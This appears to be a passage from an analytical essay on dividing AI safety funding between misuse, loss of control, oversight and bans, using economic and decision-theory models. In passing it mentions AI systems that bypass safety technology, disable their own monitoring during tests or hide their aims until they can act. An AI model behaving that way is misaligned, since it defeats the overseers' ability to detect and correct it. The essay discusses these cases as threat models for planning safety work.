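| 40% | $0 (developer holds it back) | $0 |
| 10% | −$700 billion | $0 (regulator blocks it) |
| 2% | +$100 billion | +$100 billion |

Without licensing, research that cuts the risk from 40% to 10% costs society $700 billion, because it leads to a release that wouldn't otherwise have happened. With licensing, the same research does no harm. Further research that cuts the risk from 10% to 2% is worth $800 billion without licensing but only $100 billion with it, because the regulator would have blocked a release at 10% risk. Licensing and alignment research are therefore complements in the first reduction and substitutes in the second.

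### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse of a weakest-link structure. They ask how humanity might survive for thousands of years and identify four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough.

| Layer | What saves humanity | Main difficulties, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Building an extremely powerful AI system proves too hard | AI keeps improving, and millions of systems with merely human abilities might be dangerous enough |
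| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | Lack of agreement, large rewards for continuing, and a race among developers |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Conflict with people over resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fallible people and switches, with small risks adding up over time |

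To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the layers before it have failed:

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

The letters stand for the four layers in the order of the table. Every factor after the first is conditional, so the formula doesn't require the layers to be independent. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, destruction has a 66% chance, and if each has a 90% chance, it has a one in ten thousand chance. Cappelen and colleagues think anyone that optimistic is overconfident, and put the risk at 5% or more.

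In this parallel structure the layers are substitutes. If each layer has a 50% chance of success, raising alignment's chance to 60% cuts the risk of destruction by 1.25 percentage points. If the world were already 90% likely to agree on a ban, the same improvement would cut the risk by only 0.25 points. Someone who takes this model at face value might conclude that success in one area makes all the others less urgent, which is the opposite of the weakest-link advice.

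The two pictures are compatible because their parts are different. The weakest-link view lists routes to catastrophe, all of which need blocking, while *AI Survival Stories* lists things that might block all of them at once. A ban does that. Alignment does it only under the paper's broad definition, on which powerful systems don't destroy humanity because their goals prevent it. The cultist's obedient model fails that test, even though it does exactly what its user wants. So the paper's alignment layer contains two requirements, that systems don't turn on humanity by themselves and that they don't do so on somebody's orders. (Where AI gives only a little help to an already powerful terrorist group, Cappelen and colleagues allow that the catastrophe might count as having another cause.)

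Separating those requirements gives a mixed structure:

```
Humanity survives (either branch is enough)
├── AI never becomes extremely powerful
└── AI becomes extremely powerful, and both routes are blocked
    ├── Loss of control: alignment or oversight works
    └── Misuse: safeguards against it work
```

Suppose the chance of a plateau is 40%. Without one, alignment has a 50% chance of working, oversight has a 50% chance of working if alignment fails, and safeguards against misuse have a 70% chance of working. The chance of survival is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 71.5%. Ignoring misuse would raise it to 85%.

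Raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 60% adds 2.1 points to the chance of survival. It would add 3 points if the safeguards against misuse were certain to work, so those safeguards complement alignment. It would add only 0.7 points if the chance of a plateau were 80%, so a ban, which would make a plateau more likely, is a substitute for alignment. A grant for alignment research therefore becomes more valuable if work on misuse safeguards succeeds and less valuable if work on a ban succeeds.

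Over long periods, the parts are in series again, because a layer that protects humanity for thousands of years has to work in every one of those years. An oversight system with a 0.1% chance of catastrophic failure each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues add that developers would probably use any safe period to build more powerful systems, which the existing safeguards would then have to withstand.

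They also see a conflict between preventing accidents and banning dangerous research, since a serious accident may persuade the world to act. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody stops further progress, and in 2040 a more powerful system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. On this view, safety workers should prepare to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban. The view also gives a reason to make developers pay for harm afterwards rather than license releases in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents.

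The historical evidence on whether accidents stop a technology is mixed. Cappelen and colleagues say the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, but they also note that cars kill more than a million people a year without being banned. They accept that preventing an accident would avoid the deaths it would have caused and might barely change the chance of a ban. Since the benefit is certain and the political effect is a guess, only unusually good evidence could justify letting a preventable accident happen.

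### A climb to Armageddon

A related argument is that safety work can make the first disaster worse by delaying it. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) uses the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be better not to give it to her, because with chalk she would climb higher before falling and might die rather than break a few bones.

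For AI the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a philosophical puzzle in which reasonable-looking premises lead to the very implausible conclusion that we shouldn't provide safety measures. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterilised scalpel doesn't later become more dangerous.

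The effect can be large if the premises hold. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of failing each year until it first fails, and that the damage from a failure grows by 4% a year. The expected damage is then about 1.6 times the damage from a failure at the start. If safety work cuts the annual chance to 5%, failure still comes eventually, but usually later, and the expected damage rises to 4.3 times the damage from a failure at the start.

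One group of critics, whom the paper calls optimists, denies that failure is certain because they think safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Causing damage doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. And even if AI strengthened defence and attack equally, their balance would fluctuate, so attack would sometimes get ahead. These are good reasons to expect some failures while AI keeps growing more powerful, but they don't show that it must keep doing so. In the numerical example, if a ban or a lasting technical solution ended the danger after ten years, halving the annual chance of failure would cut the expected damage from 0.79 to 0.49 of the initial level. Safety work would reduce the expected damage as long as the danger ended within 33 years.

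Other critics object to judging the world by its first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first disaster bigger but is obviously right. They concede the example and reply that AI is less clear-cut. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and a reputation for safety might attract investment that brings the final disaster sooner. Both effects are possible, but the conclusion then depends on how people respond to disasters and how investors respond to safety, and the paper measures neither.

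Some critics hope that a more serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, but that doesn't follow if people use what they learn from one fall to change the next climb. Other critics say the benefits of AI during the climb could outweigh even a terrible fall, which Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on.

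The last reply is that vaccines and emergency shutdown systems could limit the damage even if failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind but worry that they might change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But they don't explain why a stock of vaccines would spread failures out like this, and they admit that some measures could both prevent failures and limit the damage, as handles on a rock face could both prevent a climber's fall and soften it.

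The argument is most persuasive against safety work that mainly lets developers build and sell more powerful systems. It doesn't apply to limits on computing power, which restrict how powerful those systems become, and Cappelen and colleagues mention hardware restrictions as one policy that might follow from it. The argument is also weaker when AI is already very powerful. As they acknowledge, if there is a maximum amount of damage, safety measures that allow more powerful systems do no further harm once a failure would already cause that maximum. So somebody who thinks the next generation of AI could kill everyone has little reason to withhold safety measures from it.

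### Which areas are complements

None of these relations makes the main routes to catastrophe strict weakest links. That would require the smaller danger to threaten only futures that the larger one would ruin anyway, and nobody has shown this for misuse and loss of control. Shared causes, such as an AI race, make the risks partly overlap. The relations between particular kinds of safety work vary much more than those between the risks.

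| Pair | Most likely relation | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities, and regulation | Strong complements | Developers who act on test results voluntarily |
| Alignment research, and securing model weights | Complements | Developers who are themselves malicious |
| Alignment research, and safeguards against misuse | Complements, weak if both risks are small | Methods that make a model obey anyone |
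| Alignment research, and oversight of AI systems | Substitutes, since both guard against loss of control | Oversight that depends on aligned AI monitors |
| A lasting ban, and work on particular routes | Substitutes | A ban that depends on technical work for its enforcement |
| Training for helpfulness alone, and preventing misuse | In conflict | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Preventing accidents, and winning support for a ban | Possibly in conflict | Bans that follow from near misses or public debate |

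Slower development and alignment research are the hardest pair to judge, because a slowdown leaves less danger for the research to remove but gives researchers more time to remove it. In the rush example, halving the chance of a rush cut the value of an alignment programme from 4 points to 2. The programme would be worth 4 points again only if the extra time let it eliminate the risk of loss of control in a rush instead of halving it.

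## Increasing returns and the case for concentrating effort

To work out how to divide a budget, Elga and colleagues assumed that every dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the one before. But in some work, the first dollars may only rent an office and hire a director, with results coming later. Returns are increasing over any range in which each further unit of effort achieves more than the last. If p(x) is a route's survival probability after x units of work, this means p″(x) > 0. Since p can't rise above 100%, returns can't increase for ever, and the usual picture is an S-shaped curve that steepens and then flattens.

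Increasing returns are most extreme when effort has no effect below a threshold. Suppose two independent routes each have a survival probability of 50%. Ten units of work on a route raise this to 90%, and anything less does nothing. If a funder splits ten units evenly, overall survival stays at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If she puts all ten on one route, it rises to 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Ten more units on the other route bring it to 81%. Each block of ten units multiplies overall survival by 1.8, so the first adds 20 percentage points and the second, starting from a higher base, adds 36.

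The finished plan puts ten units on each route. But a funder who kept the two routes level throughout would stay at 25% until she had spent her twentieth unit. So even when an even split is the right final allocation, keeping the routes level along the way can be the wrong way to reach it.

Increasing returns don't always justify concentration, because complementarity between the routes pulls the other way. Suppose instead that the first five units on a route raise its survival probability to 68% and the next five raise it to 90%. Returns are increasing, since the first five units add 18 points and the next five add 22. Yet splitting ten units gives 0.68 × 0.68, or 46%, which is slightly better than 45%. For two identical routes and a budget of B, putting everything on one beats an even split only if

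p(0) × p(B) > p(B/2)²

In this example, concentrating effort is better only if a half-finished programme leaves its route below about 67%, so the curve must bend quite sharply.

### Where a threshold could come from

Fixed costs are the most familiar source of increasing returns. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an MRI scanner, whose cost per scan falls the more hours it is used. Similarly, a team studying the inner workings of large AI models needs computers, and engineers to run them, before it can do its first experiment.

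Shared tools are a fixed cost that many teams can split. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and databases as examples. In AI safety, the tool might be a platform for testing models, which might serve more than one route. If the platform accounts for six of the ten units in the first example, and both routes can use it, the second programme costs only four units and the funder reaches 81% after spending 14 units. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues call such savings economies of scope, and report that studies find them more often than the reverse, though the evidence is mixed. The funder therefore has a reason to finish a shared tool first, but the tool also makes the second route cheaper.

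Some results are worthless until they are complete. For example, a proof that an AI system will never exceed its permissions guarantees nothing if one step is missing. But unfinished work is often useful for something else. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890 and used Kempe's method to prove that five are enough.

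Laws come closest to having a true threshold, since a bill with 49 votes out of 100 does not pass. However, campaigners rarely know how much work it will take to win the remaining votes. Suppose the work needed on each route is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 units, independently of the other route, and the funder must divide her money before she finds out. Each unit then raises the chance of success on that route by five percentage points, which raises the chance of surviving that route by two points.

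| Work on the two routes | Survival if both thresholds are known to be 10 | Survival if each could be anywhere from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 and 5 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 and 0 | 45% | 35% |
| 10 and 10 | 81% | 49% |
| 20 and 0 | 45% | 45% |

In the last column, an even split is slightly better with either budget. So to justify concentrating her money, the funder needs to know that a threshold exists and have good reason to think that half her money would fall short of it.

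### Critical mass

People who run universities have long argued that researchers need a critical mass of colleagues. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure it. In their model, the total strength of a group of N people is

S = aN + ½bN(N − 1)

where a is the average strength of a member working alone and b is the average value of a link between two members. Strength per person rises in a straight line with N until the group is too big for everybody to work with everybody else. It then breaks into subgroups, and strength per person levels off or rises more slowly.

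Suppose that strength per person is 20 + 2N in groups of up to 12 people and 44 in anything larger. A new member adds 38 to a group of four, 62 to a group of ten and 44 to a group of twenty. A newcomer to a group smaller than about six would add more by joining a large group. Kenna and Berche call this size the critical mass, and in their model it is always half the size at which the curve of strength per person changes slope. They advise supporting medium-sized groups before large ones, while small groups try to reach critical mass.

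Kenna and Berche fitted the model to the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels graded the work of university research groups. They estimated the critical mass at about 6 people in applied mathematics, 13 in physics, 20 in the medical sciences and no more than 2 in pure mathematics. In computer science, which is probably the closest of these subjects to technical AI safety, estimates of 6, 16 and 25 fitted the data about equally well. They think this is because computer science is a mixture of several subfields.

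None of these numbers is a threshold like the one in the two-route example. In the invented group, each of the four people has a strength of 28, compared with 44 in a large group, so they are less productive but still useful. The evidence for even this gentler effect is disputed. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same model, accepts that citation-based analyses have found no sign of a critical mass, and that some small groups do better than some large ones. Departments may also grow because they are already good. Kenna and Berche reject this as the main explanation, because quality should then keep rising with size, but it could still explain part of the slope.

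However, a real threshold would be hard to see in this kind of data, because groups that never reach it tend to close. The smallest chemistry group in the exercise had ten members, and Kenna and Berche think most smaller groups had already disappeared.

### What happens as grants and teams grow

Studies of research funding are less favourable to concentration. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, found 19 studies that compared the size of grants with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants made no difference, reduced performance, or brought stagnant or diminishing returns above some level. The other two found a benefit but didn't check whether it diminished as grants grew. The level above which returns weakened varied a lot. In one set of American medical grants, output rose only modestly above about $300,000 and fell above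 $750,000, while in another, diminishing returns set in above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large.

A funder may do well to spread money across researchers even if better-funded researchers write better papers. According to *Big Science vs. Little Science*, the best article by a researcher with twice the average grant should attract 58% more citations than the best article by one researcher with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the best article from a pair of researchers who each have an average grant. Funding two researchers works better because nobody can tell beforehand who will write the important paper.

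Returns to team size also tend to diminish. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied 398 heads of life-science groups in the UK and found that doubling a group's size less than doubles its output. They recommend funding more small groups, unless junior researchers cost less than a fifth as much as the head. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) looked at 1.5 million papers written in response to crises and found that impact grew roughly with the logarithm of team size. *Synergy, not size* (2025) weighs the gains from a larger team against the growing difficulty of organising it, and finds a best size in only some subjects, including physics and philosophy.

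The evidence for economies of scale in research is stronger for institutions than for teams. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues found 42 studies of scale in research that reached either one overall verdict or none. Fifteen found economies of scale, nine found diseconomies, seven found constant returns, and three found that benefits turn to losses beyond a certain size. Among studies of whole universities and institutes, nine found economies and three found diseconomies, while among studies of research teams, three found each. This may be because a university can share equipment and lawyers among many teams, but the studies didn't try to separate the causes.

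*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a field whose researchers must absorb each other's results before they can add to them. The faster the field moves, the more of their time this takes. In the model, the speed of progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so a field has to quadruple in size to double its speed.

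AI safety could still be an exception. Most of these studies count papers and citations, which can accumulate long before anyone solves the problem. A team that gets halfway to a reliable lie detector for AI systems might publish ten papers without reducing the risk. The studies would then show steady returns, even though the work would reduce risk only once it passed a threshold.

### The O-ring theory

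The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied the lesson to any product that takes many tasks to make and that a mistake in any one task can ruin. Leaving out capital, expected output is

Y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake, and qᵢ is the share of the product's value that worker i can be expected to preserve. Small differences in skill add up quickly. Ten workers who each succeed 95% of the time make a perfect product 60% of the time, and ten who each succeed 90% of the time manage only 35%. Kremer also assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

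A good worker is worth more to a firm whose other workers are good, so the firms with the best staff bid the most for the next good recruit. Suppose two workers succeed 90% of the time, two succeed 60% of the time, and each product needs two workers who both succeed. Pairing workers of equal skill yields 0.81 + 0.36, or 1.17 good products on average, while mixing the pairs yields 0.54 + 0.54, or 1.08.

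The firms in Kremer's model sell separate products, and the economy's output is their sum. Research teams' results may combine in other ways, so the model may not imply that the best safety researchers should all work together.

| How the two teams' results combine | Like with like | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| They add up (average number of successes) | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| One success is enough | 87.8% | 78.8% |
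| Both teams must succeed | 29.2% | 29.2% |

Forming one outstanding team makes sense when both teams are seeking the same breakthrough, such as a method of formal verification that everyone could then use. If the teams guard different routes and both must succeed, it makes no difference how people are grouped, because the overall chance of success is the product of the same four people's chances of success either way. The O-ring theory is therefore a poor argument for assigning all the best people to one route.

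Grouping the best people together does harm when one person's job is to catch another's mistakes. Kremer gives the example of an aeroplane with a backup pilot, where it is best to pair the strongest worker with the weakest. Two strong and two weak pilots could form mixed crews that each succeed 96% of the time, or matched crews that succeed 99% and 84% of the time. An organisation that relies on colleagues to review each other's safety work should probably spread its best reviewers around.

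Kremer's model of work done in stages assumes that workers notice a mistake before the next stage begins. It puts the most reliable people last, because a mistake there destroys everything the earlier stages have produced. Rembrandt, for example, let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should save its best people for the final checks before release. This reasoning may not apply, though, because a flaw in an AI system's training might stay hidden until long after release.

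Some tasks aren't like this. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* discusses Garett Jones's version of the theory, which adds a second, "foolproof" kind of work. Searching a model for ways around its safeguards seems closer to that kind, since a weak tester who finds nothing doesn't spoil what a strong one finds.

The evidence on star researchers is mixed. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of inventors, links stars to inventions with more impact but less novelty. In Kremer's model, expensive equipment should go to the people who make the fewest mistakes. Yet Aagaard and colleagues describe a study of 12 Scandinavian centres of excellence in which large grants did less for groups already at the top than for less recognised ones. They also cite a South African study in which each extra publication by holders of well-funded research chairs cost 22 times as much as one by comparable researchers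 without chairs.

### Specialists in a balanced field

Kremer's model also helps explain why cities specialise. People with rare skills need a large population to find equally skilled partners, so Fred Astaire, from Omaha, and Ginger Rogers, from Independence, Missouri, had to go to New York to meet each other. Kremer suggests cars in Detroit, fashion in Milan and country music in Nashville as examples. A city can specialise like this without leaving the world short of other goods, because other cities produce them.

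It takes a researcher years to learn how to find flaws in a neural network, and years to learn how DNA firms screen their orders, so very few researchers should try to do both. The field is still balanced if some specialize in one and some in the other, and is concentrated only if nearly all of them specialize in the same one.

Foundations have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose ten foundations have two units each, and each must spend half a unit learning about a route before it can choose good grants there. If every foundation covers both routes, together they spend ten units on learning and have five left for grants on each route. If five foundations specialise in each route, they spend five units on learning and have 7.5 left for each.

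A specialist still needs to know what everyone else is doing. If other funders have put eight units into a programme that needs ten, a foundation's two units will raise that route's survival probability from 50% to 90%, whereas they would achieve nothing on an untouched route. But if the programme already has its ten units, two more add nothing, and the foundation would do better to look for partners on the other route.

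The best grant size for a researcher may not be the best one for the field. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that scientists tended to open up more new topics with larger grants, but that the smallest grants gave the funder the most for its money.

### When the second half never comes

An online post, *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, gives two reasons to expect diminishing returns instead. Competent funders buy the most efficient interventions first, so the later ones are worse. And since a risk can't fall below zero, extra spending must eventually remove less of it. The second reason is compatible with a threshold early in a programme. The first is stronger, but it assumes that funders can buy each intervention separately, which they can't do with the parts of a treaty.

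If returns diminish, concentrating effort can be a serious mistake. Suppose the first five units spent on a route raise its survival probability from 50% to 80%, and the next five raise it to 90%. Splitting ten units evenly between two such routes gives an overall survival probability of 64%, while putting them all on one gives 45%. Concentrating therefore loses 19 points, almost as much as the 20 points that splitting loses when there is a sharp threshold at ten units. A funder who thought that either both routes had diminishing returns or both had the threshold should concentrate only if she thought the threshold was at least about as likely as not. For ordinary research, the studies of grants and teams suggest that diminishing returns are more likely. Legislation and large shared facilities are more likely to be exceptions.

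Concentration also relies on money that may not arrive. A funder might have five units now and hope for five more next year. If she starts the threshold programme, she gains 20 points if the second instalment comes and nothing if it doesn't. Ordinary research might gain her six points from the first instalment and four from the second. The threshold programme is then the better choice only if the second instalment is more than 37.5% likely.

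A field can also stop after the first programme. By then it will have spent years hiring people and building laboratories for one route, and those people will have good reasons to want more money for it. Aagaard and colleagues cite an old warning that concentrated research units become self-perpetuating, which leaves the funding system less able to respond to new priorities. In the two-route example, a field that never moved on would stay at 45% however much more it spent, and would miss the larger gain. Funders could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance what would count as finishing the first programme, and by keeping a few people working on the second route who could later lead its programme.

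## Choosing where to work when the bottleneck is unknown

A funder who plans to complete programmes one at a time has to decide which comes first. On the weakest-link view, it should be the one that addresses the bottleneck, but AI risk researchers disagree about where the bottleneck is.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds the experts could read each other's answers and revise their own. The experts listed the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but it appeared on only 27% of lists. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5%.

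The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first with no additional measures against it and then with pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | No additional measures (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
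| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The intervals overlap too much to show which of these risks is worst. They also understate the disagreement among experts, because they describe only the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures in different rows come partly from different people.

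A single category can also include several routes to harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident, so two experts who both rank it first might want to fund different work. The survey also counts a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths as a catastrophe. Experts who think misuse is more likely to do that much damage could still think loss of control is more likely to cause extinction.

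The right-hand column slightly favours work on competition, where the estimated risk falls by more than half. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how much money would help, so this column is only the closest evidence they provide. They also described the measures briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

Some of the disagreement is about which routes exist. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts named what they considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One thought people worry about evil AI when they should worry about corporations using AI unethically. Another pointed to slow structural harm to society, and a third denied that current methods lead to general AI. These are selected replies, so they don't show how common each opinion is.

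### Two routes, one of them weak

Suppose one route has a protection level of 2 and the other a level of 5, and safety equals the smaller of the two. The funder knows the numbers but not which belongs to misuse and which to loss of control.

| What she does | Safety with 3 units | Average | Safety with 6 units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs one route | 5 if right, 2 if wrong | 3.5 | 5 if right, 2 if wrong | 3.5 |
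| Splits evenly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learns the answer free, then spends | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With three units, backing one route and splitting evenly give the same average result, but splitting removes the risk of choosing the wrong one. With six, splitting is clearly better, because backing the right route would raise it from 2 to 8, and the last three units would achieve nothing while the other route is still at 5.

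She could sensibly spend up to half her budget on finding out which route is weaker before funding any protection. With three units, spending 1.5 on research leaves 1.5 for the weak route, which brings it to 3.5, the same as she would get by splitting the budget. With six units, spending 3 on research leaves 3, which brings the weak route to 5, again the same as splitting.

Real research is rarely so reliable. If a study had an 80% chance of correctly identifying the weaker route, the funder with three units should pay at most about 1.1 units for it. If the chance were 60%, she should pay at most 0.5. Research is also worth less to someone who already has a good idea of the answer. If she were already 70% sure that misuse was the weaker route, she should pay at most 0.9 units to know for certain.

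These values are high because the example uses a strict weakest-link rule, under which backing the wrong route achieves nothing. With independent routes, a mistake does much less harm. Suppose the survival probabilities are 50% and 80%, so overall survival is 40%, and the budget can add a total of 20 percentage points to the two probabilities. Backing the right route raises overall survival to 56%, backing the wrong one raises it to 50%, and splitting the budget evenly raises it to 54%. In this case, the funder should pay no more than an eighth of her budget to learn which route is which.

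### Rules for dividing the money

Funders who agree on all these numbers can still divide the money differently, because they follow different decision rules.

- **Expected value:** choose the plan with the best average result.
- **Maximin:** choose the plan whose worst result is best.
- **Minimax regret:** for each possible state of the world, compare a plan's result with the best she could have achieved had she known. The shortfall is her regret, and she chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.
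- **Proportional division:** give each route a share equal to her credence (her degree of belief) that it is the weaker one.

When the two possibilities are equally likely, all four rules allow an even split. They give different answers if she is 70% sure that misuse is at 2 and loss of control is at 5.

| Rule | Misuse gets, of 3 units | Safety if she is right / wrong | Average | Misuse gets, of 6 units | Safety if she is right / wrong | Average |
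|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3 | 5 / 2 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 6.5 / 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Maximin or minimax regret | 1.5 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 / 5 | 5 |
| Proportional division | 2.1 | 4.1 / 2.9 | 3.74 | 4.2 | 6.2 / 3.8 | 5.48 |

With the small budget, a funder maximizing expected value puts everything on misuse, and would even at 51% confidence. Her average gain over an even split would then be only 0.03, which is a poor reason to accept a nearly even chance of ending at 2. Maximin, by contrast, ignores her credence altogether, so even if she were 99% sure, she would still send half her money to the route that almost certainly doesn't need it.

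Whether she should avoid the gamble depends on how each unit of protection changes the chance of survival. If each unit adds ten percentage points, an even chance of 50% or 20% is a 35% chance of survival, and someone who cares only whether humanity survives gains nothing by removing the gamble. If each unit instead halves the remaining risk, a level of 5 leaves a 3% risk and a level of 2 leaves 25%, for an average of 14%. Splitting lowers the risk to 9%. Diminishing returns therefore favour hedging even for a funder who maximises expected value.

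Maximin and minimax regret agree in the table because the two possible worlds are mirror images. They diverge if, say, a unit of money buys twice as much protection against misuse as against loss of control. With three units, maximin puts one on misuse and two on loss of control, which guarantees a safety level of 4. Minimax regret puts 1⅓ on misuse because she could miss a larger gain if misuse is the weaker route. The best possible result is 6 in that case, compared with 5 if loss of control is weaker.

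According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to divide effort in proportion to expected harm. In the example, proportional division gives up an average of 0.36 of a unit with the small budget and only 0.12 with the large one, so it is a tolerable compromise for a large foundation and a worse one for a small donor. Ignorance justifies some spreading, but it doesn't excuse the people who spread money too evenly in Elga and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers had given them the probabilities.

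### Letting attackers find the weak point

A cheaper way to learn which link is weakest, used in computer security, is to wait until somebody attacks it. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected, but criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to foreign cash machines and to purchases where nobody handled the card. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments.

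In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible threats. She knows what each defence costs but is unsure what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the attack costs and in each round uses the cheapest attack that still works, if it is profitable. The table compares a defender who must buy all her defences at the start with one who can buy more after seeing what the attacker does.

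| Uncertainty about attack costs (σ) | Defences bought, one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first, repeated chances | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A little uncertainty leads the defender with one chance to buy an extra defence. When uncertainty is high, she buys none, because she would probably choose the wrong ones. The defender with repeated chances always buys something, then repairs each weakness as the attacker exposes it. At moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), she suffers more attacks than the defender with one chance but earns a 53% return on her security spending, compared with 31%. Böhme and Moore conclude that spending too little on security at first can be rational. They also note that the model counts only the defender's own losses, not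 the harm that insecure systems do to others.

The strategy works only if the defender survives the attacks. In the model, each attack costs $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset, so a dozen cost $300,000, which the defender can absorb. If each attack instead had a 10% chance of destroying the asset, the asset would have only a 28% chance of surviving a dozen. Waiting for the first failure is useless if that failure is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

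Near misses might provide the same information without a catastrophe. If a model helped a criminal make a harmless version of a toxin, or disabled its monitoring during a test, developers would learn of a weak point. This works only if the near miss comes before the disaster and exposes the same weakness, and if somebody notices it in time to act.

Near misses are also a biased guide to where the risk is greatest. Suppose that, on average, safeguards against misuse fail ten times a year, with one failure in a thousand causing catastrophe, while control of AI systems fails once a decade, with one failure in five causing catastrophe. The annual risk of catastrophe is then about 1% from misuse and 2% from loss of control. After five years, a funder would have seen about 50 misuse failures, with a 60% chance of having seen no control failures. If she funded work on the problem with more incidents,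 she would choose the less dangerous one. A system that hides its aims until it can act on them would make the bias worse, since its developers might see no near misses at all.

Defenders can also look for weaknesses before criminals attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds a stage to Böhme and Moore's model in which a defender spends money before deployment to reduce her uncertainty about a system's weaknesses and make attacks more expensive. AI developers do something similar when they pay testers to break a model before its release. Another extension, *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (2018), considers insurers who share information from past claims, so that one company can learn from another's losses. AI developers could likewise learn from each other by sharing reports of small failures, although they couldn't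 learn from a failure that ends civilisation.

### Hazards that choose their target

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a budget among sites that need protection when every dollar has a constant effect. Against chance events such as earthquakes, the defender should concentrate on the priority sites where money has the most impact. Against an adversary such as a burglar, who looks for weaknesses, she should spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither strategy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

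Suppose a harmful attempt would succeed 80% of the time through one entry point and 50% of the time through another. A grant could take 10 percentage points off the first figure or 20 off the second. If attempts come through either at random, the grant should go to the second entry point, which lowers the average success rate from 65% to 55%. If attackers always choose the easier way in, only improving the first entry point helps, lowering the rate from 80% to 70%.

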